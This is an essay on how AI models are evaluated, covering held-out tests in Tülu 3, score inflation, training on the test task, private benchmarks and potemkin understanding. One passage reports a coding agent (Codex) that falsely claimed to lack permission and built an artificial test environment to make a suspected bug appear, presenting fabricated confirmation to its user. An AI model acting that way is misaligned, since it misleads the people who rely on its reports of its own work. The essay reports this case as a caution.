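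The expense limits the number of tasks, and having few tasks makes the scores less certain. For a model with an accuracy of about 70 per cent, the margin of error is 4 points with 500 questions and 7 points with 159. If all 11 tasks count equally, a model that fails one completely instead of completing it perfectly loses 9 points from its average. Epoch's models had only one attempt at each task in October, so the scores don't show how much another attempt would have changed them. Fable 5.2's lead of 17 points in November is large enough to take seriously, but a lead of 5 would mean little in a test this small.

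The tests are hard to repeat for different reasons. Actors improvise, so no two consultations are the same. As a partial check, Tu and colleagues had actors in both Canada and India perform 40 of the cases, and diagnostic accuracy was equivalent in the two countries. Epoch can repeat its tests as long as it keeps the tasks and standards the same, but outsiders can't easily check how its staff apply the standards.

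Anyone can rerun an interview with Kim and colleagues' software. Kim and colleagues report that the scores vary less between runs than when a model judges a single answer. But models that give different answers get different follow-up questions, so they do not sit the same examination. Oral examinations in schools have the same drawback, since a good examiner asks a strong candidate harder questions. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using the follow-ups to understand a model rather than to rank it. This is sound advice for any flexible test, because a developer can learn a lot from a conversation that would be an unfair basis for choosing between two products.

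### What an explanation proves

Oral examiners ask for explanations partly to find out whether an answer came from luck or memory. If Maya says that she added the tops and then the bottoms, her teacher learns what to correct. The teacher assumes that Maya is describing what she did. People often give sincere reasons for a choice that had other causes, but a pupil's account of a written calculation is usually accurate enough to be useful.

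The assumption that an explanation shows how an answer was reached is weaker for a language model. When an interviewer asks how it found an answer, the model generates its explanation one token at a time, just as it generated the answer. Its input includes the original question and its earlier reply, so it can write a plausible derivation whether or not it used one. Suppose a model reproduces 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 because it saw the result many times in training. If asked to explain, it may correctly describe how to use common denominators, even though it didn't get the answer that way.

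It helps if the model writes its working before the answer, because the working can then influence the answer. At every turn of a consultation, AMIE wrote notes that summarized the symptoms, listed possible diagnoses and identified missing information. It then drafted a reply and revised it. The notes might still leave out something that mattered, or include a reason that made no difference. A tester can check by altering the notes and seeing whether the reply changes. If the tester replaces chest pain with a sore knee as the main concern in the notes, and AMIE gives the same advice, the notes were not guiding the advice.

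Experiments like this are better evidence than the model's own account. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the doctors' transcripts, they learned that its advantage did not depend on its own questions, which AMIE could not have reported reliably. In an interview, the closest equivalent is a follow-up question that changes the problem. A model that explains common denominators well and then gets 1/2 + 1/5 wrong can't apply the method it described. Similarly, a model may recite a definition correctly without being able to use the concept. If the model gets the new sum and several others like it right, the tester has good evidence that it can add fractions, which is usually what the test was for, but still doesn't know how it found 5/6 the first time.

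A demonstration can also mislead. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said it had written a test that confirmed this. Luu asked for a video of the program running in its normal environment. The agent falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered a video from a different test setup, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and got a different result. The agent had built an artificial environment that made the bug appear.

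This is one engineer's experience with a model from 2025, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It didn't discourage Luu, since the agent's next suggestion was correct and the work still saved a great deal of time. But Luu's questioning was a thorough oral examination by most standards. Luu rejected weak answers and demanded proof, then better proof, and the agent met each request with something more convincing. Luu found the error only by checking without the agent's help.

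An explanation can still be worth marking in itself when giving one is part of the task, as when a doctor tells a patient why a test is necessary or a lawyer gives a court reasons for a claim. An examiner can judge whether the explanation is accurate, complete and clear to the person who needs it. The specialists and actors who rated AMIE made similar judgements about how it communicated with patients. Their ratings are evidence of how well AMIE explained things, whatever process produced its diagnoses.

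## Separate tests for developing a model and for judging it: Tülu 3

When developers use the same test to guide a model's training and to report how good the finished model is, the score can overstate how well the model does on other tasks. One remedy is to keep a second set of tests unused until the model is finished. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, did this with Tülu 3, a family of language models from 2024, and published the scores on both sets.

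### Score inflation in schools

Schools faced this problem first. A test can include only a small part of what pupils should learn. Writing in Education Week (2008), the measurement researcher Daniel Koretz compared this to a political poll, which questions a few people to learn about many. The sampling does little harm when little depends on the result, but schools that face consequences for their scores have a strong incentive to teach the tested content at the expense of the rest. Scores then rise faster than learning, which Koretz calls score inflation.

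Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics, the test covers four of them, and pupils can answer half the questions on every topic. Their test score of 50 per cent accurately measures their knowledge of the whole course. Teachers then move lesson time from the other six topics to the tested four, and pupils now get 80 per cent on the tested topics and 40 per cent on the rest. Although nobody has cheated and every test question belongs to the course, the test score has risen by 30 points while knowledge of the whole course has risen by only 6, to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56 per cent.

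Koretz wrote that some of the most serious examples came from KIRIS, Kentucky's state test in the 1990s. KIRIS scores had shown large gains, and RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* examined how far those gains reflected real learning. A common check is to compare a state's results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that schools have little reason to prepare for. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, and it reports no results for individual schools or pupils. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* made this comparison after researchers noticed an unusual relationship between scores on the Texas state test and scores on tests they had administered themselves.

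*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state scores still rose faster than NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, compared with about 0.08 in earlier studies. An extra 0.05 is small, but over ten years on an unchanged test it would add up to 0.25, enough to make an average pupil look better than 60 per cent of the original group. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because state and national tests cover partly different content.

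The state tests can exaggerate progress, but they still help to show where it is happening. Nearly every pupil takes them, so chance affects their trends less than NAEP's. Reardon and colleagues found that a corrected estimate based on state scores can be closer to the true national trend than the NAEP result.

### Which tests Ai2 kept unseen

Ai2 began with Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. It trained them further on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally with rewards for answers that software could check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists the skills Ai2 wanted to improve and the tests it used for each.

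| Skill | Development tests | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Programming | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Following instructions | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Six safety tests | None |

The team used the development tests to choose training data, methods and settings, and did not look at its models' scores on the unseen tests while making those choices. It also searched its training data for test questions and removed them. It could not do the same for Llama's original training data, because Meta had not published it.

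Unseen tests are necessary even if no test question enters the training data, because choosing the version of a model that scores best also inflates its score. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and developers test each on 500 questions. If the results vary independently, the highest scorer will get about 74 per cent on average, but only about 70 on a new test. Checkpoints from one training run give similar answers, so the real effect would be smaller, but developers make many such choices. For example, Ai2 picked its final 8-billion-weight model from a series of checkpoints because it did best overall on MATH and IFEval.

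### What the two sets of scores showed

Lambert and colleagues paired one development test with one unseen test for each skill except safety. The final 70-billion-parameter model averaged 80.7 per cent on the development tests and 44.4 per cent on the unseen ones. This gap is a poor measure of overfitting because the unseen tests are harder. For instance, GPQA, an unseen test, has graduate-level science questions, while many questions in MMLU, a development test, are much easier.

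A better comparison is how much each score changed between the first round of training and the finished model.

| Skill | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Programming | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Following instructions | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
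| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the later training raised scores on tests the team had not consulted. The programming results are erratic partly because the unseen test has only 148 problems, so the smaller model's 4.1-point drop amounts to six problems.

Mathematics is the clearest exception. The larger model gained 9.3 points on MATH and almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen test. Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and their models had learned to use it everywhere. On DeepMind Mathematics, this often interfered with the models' working and prevented the marking program from finding the answer. The larger model may therefore have improved at mathematics more than its score on the unseen test shows, but its habit of using LaTeX would also have caused trouble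 for a user who wanted plain numbers.

The team also trained copies of the 8-billion-weight model without certain kinds of data, which shows more directly what each kind contributed. Adding mathematics data raised the score on MATH from 23.5 to 31.5 and on DeepMind Mathematics from 23.3 to 32.3, so the gain was at least as large on the second test. Adding synthetic data aimed at particular skills, including following precise instructions, raised the IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8, but the IFEval-OOD score fell slightly, from 18.0 to 17.6.

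IFEval tests whether models follow 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check. Ai2 wrote IFEval-OOD with 52 new kinds, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The extra data evidently taught the model to follow the familiar kinds of instruction but not the new ones. On the development tests alone, both kinds of data would have seemed to help, and the instruction data would have seemed to help more.

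Other developers' models also did far worse on the new instructions. Meta's instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.0 per cent on IFEval and 34.5 per cent on IFEval-OOD. Some of that drop may be because the new instructions are harder. But difficulty can't explain the result of the data experiment, because both copies of the model were scored on the same two tests.

### A ranking that reversed

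The Tülu 3 paper presents its models as better than Meta's instruction-following versions of Llama. Their average score is higher on the development tests but not on the unseen tests.

| Model | Development average | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.9 | 36.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 76.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 74.1 | 51.3 |

At both sizes, Llama scored higher than Tülu 3 on six of the seven unseen tests, all except GPQA. Lambert and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable and conclude that Tülu 3 generalizes well. Tülu 3 had a higher unseen average than Hermes 3, another model built from the same Llama base. But a reader choosing between Tülu and Llama would reach opposite conclusions from the two columns.

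Several things besides overfitting could explain this. Tülu 3's biggest advantages included safety, which no unseen test measured. Without the safety scores, though, it would still lead the development average by 1.4 points at the smaller size and 1.2 at the larger. Meta may also have used some of the five older unseen tests while developing Llama, but it could not have used IFEval-OOD or HREF, which Ai2 had just created, and Llama was ahead on both. HREF is weaker evidence because a Llama model judged most of the answers on that test.

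Ai2 deserves credit for publishing figures that weaken its main claim, but it can't repeat the evaluation with the same tests. If the team trained its next model to stop using LaTeX and checked the result on DeepMind Mathematics, that test would become a development test, and the team would need a new one for the final judgement.

### A compass or a certificate

In *Compass and certificate* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo uses Scriven's distinction to explain why people disagree about benchmarks. Researchers who defend benchmarks want a compass, which shows whether a change is an improvement. Critics are usually attacking benchmarks as certificates, which show that a system is good enough for some purpose. A benchmark can work as a compass if it reliably shows whether a system got better or worse, even when the score itself is inaccurate, but a certificate requires a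 score that is a meaningful measure of how good the system is.

Image recognition provides the main evidence that improvements on a test can carry over to new data even when the scores themselves do not. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test for ImageNet, on which researchers had been competing for almost a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs of the same kinds of object from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and paying workers to select them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

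The order of the models hardly changed. The model that had been first came third, the one that had been fourth came first, and AlexNet, a famous early model, stayed at 64th. Across all the models, accuracy on the new test was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

An old score of 80 per cent therefore predicts a new one of 68.6, and an old score of 70 predicts 57.5.

Recht and colleagues conclude that scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. They could recover almost exactly the old accuracies by using only the easiest of the candidate images. If the fall had come from researchers tuning their models to the old test for years, later models should have lost more, because they had more opportunity for this. They lost slightly less, and in the formula each extra point on the old test corresponds to 1.11 points on the new one. Repeated use therefore did not noticeably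 inflate these scores, but their level still depended on small details of how people had chosen the photographs. A model could recognize images better than people do on one set but not on the other.

### Training on the test task

Researchers competing on ImageNet generally trained on the same official images, whereas developers of language models choose their own data and may prepare their models for a type of test to very different degrees. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it does not require the model to have seen any of the test questions. Developers may add practice in answering multiple-choice questions, or keep whichever training data gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable,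 but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

They tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and modelled the scores as

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

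The researchers then gave every model the same additional training and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly, some from scores no better than guessing, while the newer ones gained little. Model rankings changed, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

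In another experiment, the researchers looked at two tests in which models did not have to choose a lettered answer. Newer models had no apparent advantage on these tests until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Practice with the format explains this pattern better than memorized questions would.

The follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), recommends making such training a standard part of benchmarking. It is like giving every candidate the same preparation course before an examination. This is fair for comparing what models could do after preparation, for example when choosing one to train further. Someone who will use a model as released should care more about its score without this training. The evaluator also needs computing time and suitable training data, and such data may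 not exist for a specialized test.

Koyejo accepts that this is a limit on the ImageNet evidence. The new ImageNet test was a harder sample of the same task, and the order of models stayed the same. The order may change if there is contamination, a test that is too easy, or unequal preparation. A benchmark's direction therefore needs a different kind of evidence from its level. Tülu 3's instruction data is an example of a direction that failed, because the IFEval score rose by 19 points while there was no progress on new kinds of instruction.

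### Who pays for a mistake

Koyejo also argues that mistakes in the two uses harm different people. A developer who misreads a score during training usually wastes a round of training and can recover, but wrongly certifying a finished system on the basis of a score may harm users who had no part in the testing. A company can limit this risk by trying the system on a few customers first. A regulator often has to rely on evidence from before release, and the companies it regulates have a reason to optimize for whatever score it requires.

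Rough evidence isn't always good enough for development, because a wasted round of training on a very large model is expensive. Summative use doesn't always need an accurate measure of how well a model performs, either. A buyer who has already decided to get one of two models only needs to know which is better. Koyejo allows for such cases by basing the standard of evidence on the decision someone has to make rather than on the type of test.

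*More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar division among 19 benchmark users interviewed in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on which decisions a better score was enough to justify. Koyejo co-authored the study, so it is not independent support for the essay's argument.

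In research, an improved score was usually enough. One participant said a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Product teams used scores to check whether a new version was worse than the last, and a lower score could lead to late nights of debugging before a release. But one person who developed safety tests was very nervous when colleagues treated a benchmark result as grounds for launching a product. A policy researcher needed to know what a model could do in absolute terms, which a ranking doesn't show.

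Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. A poor result, which one research engineer called a "hammer blow", could stop work on a model, but a good result rarely established that a model was ready. This makes sense if most distortions raise benchmark scores. A model that scores poorly despite contamination and special preparation is probably weak, but a high score may be due to them. However, a fault such as Tülu 3's tendency to use LaTeX can make a capable model look weak.

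Participants were most satisfied with tests that closely resembled the task the model would be used for. People who worked on speech recognition could measure the proportion of words a model got wrong, which is nearly what their users care about. A medical researcher had found that multiple-choice questions did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings. The study shows why the same MMLU score can satisfy a doctoral student but be useless to a hospital. It can't show how common each view is, because it is small and the researchers recruited some participants through others.

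### Telling progress from noise

During training, developers compare versions of a model that may differ by only a point or two, so even a test whose scores move in the right direction helps little if those scores fluctuate widely. *olmo-eval* (2026) describes a more recent Ai2 tool that helps with this problem. It runs the same tests on successive checkpoints, reports each score with its standard error and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, and compares two checkpoints question by question.

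This last comparison can reveal improvements that are hard to detect from averages. Suppose one checkpoint gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the next gets 715. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the difference of 1.5 points has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it looks like noise. But suppose the checkpoints are both right or both wrong on 965 questions, and of the other 35, the new one gets 25 right and the old one 10. If neither were better, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. If their results instead differed on 215 questions, with the new checkpoint right on 115 and the old one on 100, the averages would be the same but the evidence of improvement would be weak.

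Ai2 presents the tool as part of everyday development and does not describe a separate set of unseen tests in the announcement. A team can use the tool to confirm that an improvement on IFEval is real, but not to find out whether it extends to other kinds of instructions.

Another way to reduce noise is to choose better questions. Early in training, a model gets nearly every hard question wrong, and late in training it gets nearly every easy one right, so those questions reveal little about its progress. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapt a method from computerized school tests, which give harder questions to pupils who answer correctly and easier ones to those who don't. They used the results of 102 other models to estimate each question's difficulty, b, and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, a. Their formula is the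 Rasch model with a added:

log-odds of a right answer = a × (ability − b)

If p is the chance of a right answer, the information the question gives about the model's ability is

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

When a is 1, a question that the model has a 50 per cent chance of getting right gives 0.25 units of information. A question it has a 95 per cent chance of getting right gives about 0.05, a fifth as much. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that would now give the most information.

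Hofmann and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of six models and six benchmarks. To measure noise, they added up all the rises and falls in score between consecutive checkpoints and divided by the overall change, so a score that climbed steadily would get about 1. The result was 6.5 with 50 well-chosen questions and 10.2 with 500 questions chosen at random. The method also avoided most questions whose answer key was wrong, because such questions separate strong models from weak ones poorly.

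The difficulty estimates depend on the models that produced them. If none of the 102 models could answer certain questions, the method treats those questions as equally hard and can't measure a stronger model's progress on them. Someone has to keep updating the estimates with new models' results. A precise score can still be inflated if the developers have prepared the model for that kind of question.

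### Hidden tests and their costs

Tülu 3's unseen tests were unseen only because the team chose not to look at the scores while developing the model. Most of the questions were public, so other developers could have trained on them. A hidden test gives stronger protection, because its owner keeps the questions secret and runs the test for everyone. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, gives competitors scores on one set of data as they work and uses a hidden set to decide the final ranking.

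Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that outsiders can't repeat a private test, study the mistakes or check whether the questions measure what the owner claims. They have to trust the owner, which may have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, for example, ranks models on private questions and also sells training data to developers. If that data resembles the questions, its customers have an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

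Test questions are also harder to keep secret than they are in schools. Pupils leave an exam with an imperfect memory of the questions, but testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the company that runs it, which could store them and later train on them. The owner of a hidden test therefore has to keep replacing questions, which makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

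Hiding the questions doesn't prevent developers from selecting their best results either. Chatbot Arena users constantly write new prompts, so nobody can memorize the test. But Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest result. As with the 20 equal checkpoints, the best of 27 scores will probably be too high even if every test was fair. Requiring developers to register each model before testing it, and to publish the result whatever it is, would address this better than keeping the questions secret.

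Truong and colleagues propose keeping questions and answers private while publishing the test's purpose, its scoring principles and the evidence that it works. They follow the example of the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner protects the current questions but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. This seems the best compromise for certificates, where a leak could put users at risk. It is less suitable for development, because a team that can't see which questions its model got wrong has little information for improving it.

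Secrecy can also hide a test's mistakes from outsiders. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which would lower them. Keeping the problems secret might have prevented the first fault, but it would have made the second much harder for outsiders to discover.

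## Potemkin Understanding: whether a right answer means the same for a model as for a student

Examiners ask a few of many possible questions and infer from the answers how a candidate would do on the rest. This works partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, as Maya did, will get nearly every addition wrong, so four questions are enough to reveal the mistake. But a model might have misunderstandings that no pupil has, and questions written for pupils could miss them.

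*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines this worry formally and tests it in an experiment. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

### Keystone questions

Someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that human misunderstandings are generally few and regular like this, and that good exam questions make use of that regularity.

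Let X be the set of all statements or examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each member of X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people hold, right or wrong. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

and no question in S is superfluous. In other words, only people who understand the concept can get every question in S right.

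Suppose pupils misjudge the size of decimals in only two ways. Some think the longer decimal is always larger, and others think the shorter one is.

| Statement | Correct answer | "Longer is larger" | "Shorter is larger" | An imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 is larger than 0.6 | False | True | False | False |
| 0.45 is larger than 0.3 | True | True | False | True |
| 9.12 is larger than 9.9 | False | True | False | True |

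The first statement identifies pupils who think longer decimals are larger, and the second identifies those who think shorter ones are larger. Together they form a keystone, because a pupil who judges both correctly can't hold either misconception. The model also judges both correctly, but then accepts that 9.12 is larger than 9.9. It therefore has potemkin understanding, which means it answers a whole keystone correctly without having the correct interpretation. A pupil with the same wrong idea about 9.12 would have misjudged the first statement.

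Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. This condition is a little stronger than necessary. The test would still be valid if models lacked some human misconceptions, as long as they had none that people don't have.

To find a keystone with certainty, researchers would need a complete list of the ways people misunderstand a concept. Nobody has such a list, so Mancoridis and colleagues relied on judgement and used a correct definition as the keystone. They reasoned that if someone can clearly define a haiku, we trust that they know what one is.

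### Defining a concept and using it

The experiment covered 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models defined each of these 32 concepts, and 94.2 per cent of their definitions were correct.

The models then had to use the concepts. In one task they classified whether examples were instances of a concept. In another they generated an instance that met extra conditions, such as containing dialogue and the word "gravity". In an editing task they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by completing a haiku with a missing section.

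GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong on concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this share because guessing gives the right answer half the time. On the doubled scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. They did not double the rates for generating and editing, where guessing would rarely succeed.

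| Model | Classifying, doubled rate | Classifying, actual errors | Generating, errors | Editing, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
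| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The models failed on just over a quarter of the classification questions, though the overall rate of 0.55 is easy to misread as failure on more than half.

Error rates also varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in generating or editing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash got every example it generated in game theory wrong. Each model generated only one example per concept, so the Gemini result is based on at most nine answers. Game theory also supplied about four fifths of the editing answers, so the overall editing rate gives little information about literature or psychology.

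Some failures may have come from the extra conditions rather than the concepts. A model could construct a game with the right equilibrium and still fail because it repeated a number, which the instructions prohibited. One of the printed conditions is impossible to meet, because it requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, but players in a symmetric game always get the same payoff when they choose the same action.

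Another reason the labels for psychological biases are uncertain is that they required difficult judgments. Three psychologists voted on whether each of 40 posts showed a given bias. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Deciding whether a complaint about a girlfriend shows "naive cynicism" is harder than counting syllables. The models had higher error rates in this domain than in the other two, and part of the difference could be reasonable disagreement with the psychologists.

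### Would people do better?

The central claim is a comparison with people, but the experiment tested only models. Mancoridis and colleagues support the human side with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions and stock problems to pass exams without understanding much. The critic wanted a human baseline, though they guessed that people would fail less often than the models did. (The post halves all three columns to undo the doubling, which makes the errors in generating and editing look half as common as they were.)

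Teachers would probably agree with the critic about definitions. Bloom's taxonomy puts remembering and applying at different levels because pupils can often do one without the other. A full examination in game theory would ask candidates to find an equilibrium as well as define one. The experiment therefore shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept, but not that a full examination would be equally poor evidence.

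Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about it. Adding the classification requirement improved results only modestly. But even a person who gets 95 per cent of such questions right would answer all ten correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

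Another experiment tested whether models were self-consistent. A model might apply a wrong idea of slant rhyme consistently, as a confused pupil would. The researchers had nine models write true and false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its example was a true one. The models contradicted themselves on 11 per cent of the examples. The figure was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Better training seems able to reduce this kind of inconsistency.

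The researchers also automated the search for potemkins. When a model answered an MMLU question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, sometimes with a deliberate error, and marked the answers. In one case, a model correctly identified second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and marked that answer wrong. Averaged over the nine models, 31 per cent of the marks were wrong. This time o3-mini did no better than average, at 33 per cent.

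Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on potemkins, since a model that marks its own wrong answer as right goes undetected. It seems to be a lower bound on mistakes of some kind, but a model that miscalculates or fails to plant a convincing error may still understand the concept. One correct answer to a four-option question is also a weak keystone, because a model can guess it.

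*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares models with people on ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out how coloured grids change. Each group of puzzles is built around a concept, such as "above and below". People and models stated the rule behind each puzzle, and the researchers separated correct rules that used the intended concept from correct rules that did not.

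| | Correct, intended | Correct, unintended | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,212 | 122 | 122 |
| Models | 686 | 158 | 70 |

About 5 per cent of people's correct rules and 19 per cent of models' were unintended. A right answer from a model was therefore weaker evidence of the intended understanding than one from a person, though still good evidence most of the time. The unintended rules also seemed to differ in kind. Models referred to objects in the grid less often than usual when they departed from the intended rule, but people did not.

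Newer models solve many more of the puzzles than these do. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 73 per cent on "above and below", compared with 14 per cent for the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B. Potemkin rates may have changed just as much since 2025. But higher accuracy alone can't show how many of the new correct answers come from the intended rule.

### When hard questions are easy and easy ones are hard

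Examiners also assume that questions have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, so they don't check whether a student who solves an olympiad problem can count. This saves a lot of testing, but the order seems to be different for models.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared students' average marks with those of eight language models on 18 Vietnamese school examinations. Mathematics was the hardest for students, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. Across the 18 exams, the correlation between students' marks and this model's was 0.04, and none of the eight models' marks correlated significantly with students'. With only 18 exams, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so a modest relationship is still possible.

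Within a subject, models and people can also differ in how their scores change as questions get harder. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers did gradually worse as questions went from beginner to expert level. On the topics where models scored lowest, they were close to guessing at every level, including beginner. The researchers suggest that difficulty for a model depends on how much its training data contains about the topic. Five people are too few to establish the human pattern, but most teachers would expect it.

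In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built a benchmark around failures on easy questions and tested 18 models on it. Most people can answer its 544 text and image questions. In one, the model sees several mugs of coffee and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout.

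The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and 100 per cent when one success in four was enough. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8 per cent. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent. Weaker models were much less consistent, and the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time reached 80 points for one of the 18 models.

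Much of the leading models' fall from 97 to 86 per cent comes from requiring four right answers instead of one. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it will get all four right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter score mostly makes a small error rate easier to see, which is useful for anyone who plans to use a model for a simple task thousands of times without supervision.

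Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a reader. The best models would presumably score above 97 per cent on easy questions chosen at random.

Even so, the benchmark undermines the usual inference that a model that can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones. Models that solve research problems in mathematics still sometimes miscount mugs, and a test made up only of hard problems would not reveal this. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so most of these mistakes are unlike Mancoridis and colleagues' potemkins. A model that misreads a neon sign may understand colours and letters but fail to see the sign correctly.

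### Do human tests lose their validity?

Michael Fauss is a researcher at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test. In *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* (2025), he argues that two common kinds of evidence for a test's validity weaken when a model takes the test.

Predictive evidence shows that scores are related to later results. SAT scores are a good guide to how students do at university, but a model has no university results to predict. Content evidence shows that the questions test the intended ability. For example, an algebra question about tennis should not require knowing the rules of tennis. A person's high algebra score suggests that they understand general laws and can use them elsewhere. Researchers don't yet know how far models learn such laws.

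Fauss also points out that test designers take some abilities for granted. The designers of a critical thinking test may allow for differences in how well people read, but assume everyone can count and knows which way is north. Models read extremely well but may lack these basic skills, as the miscounted mugs suggest.

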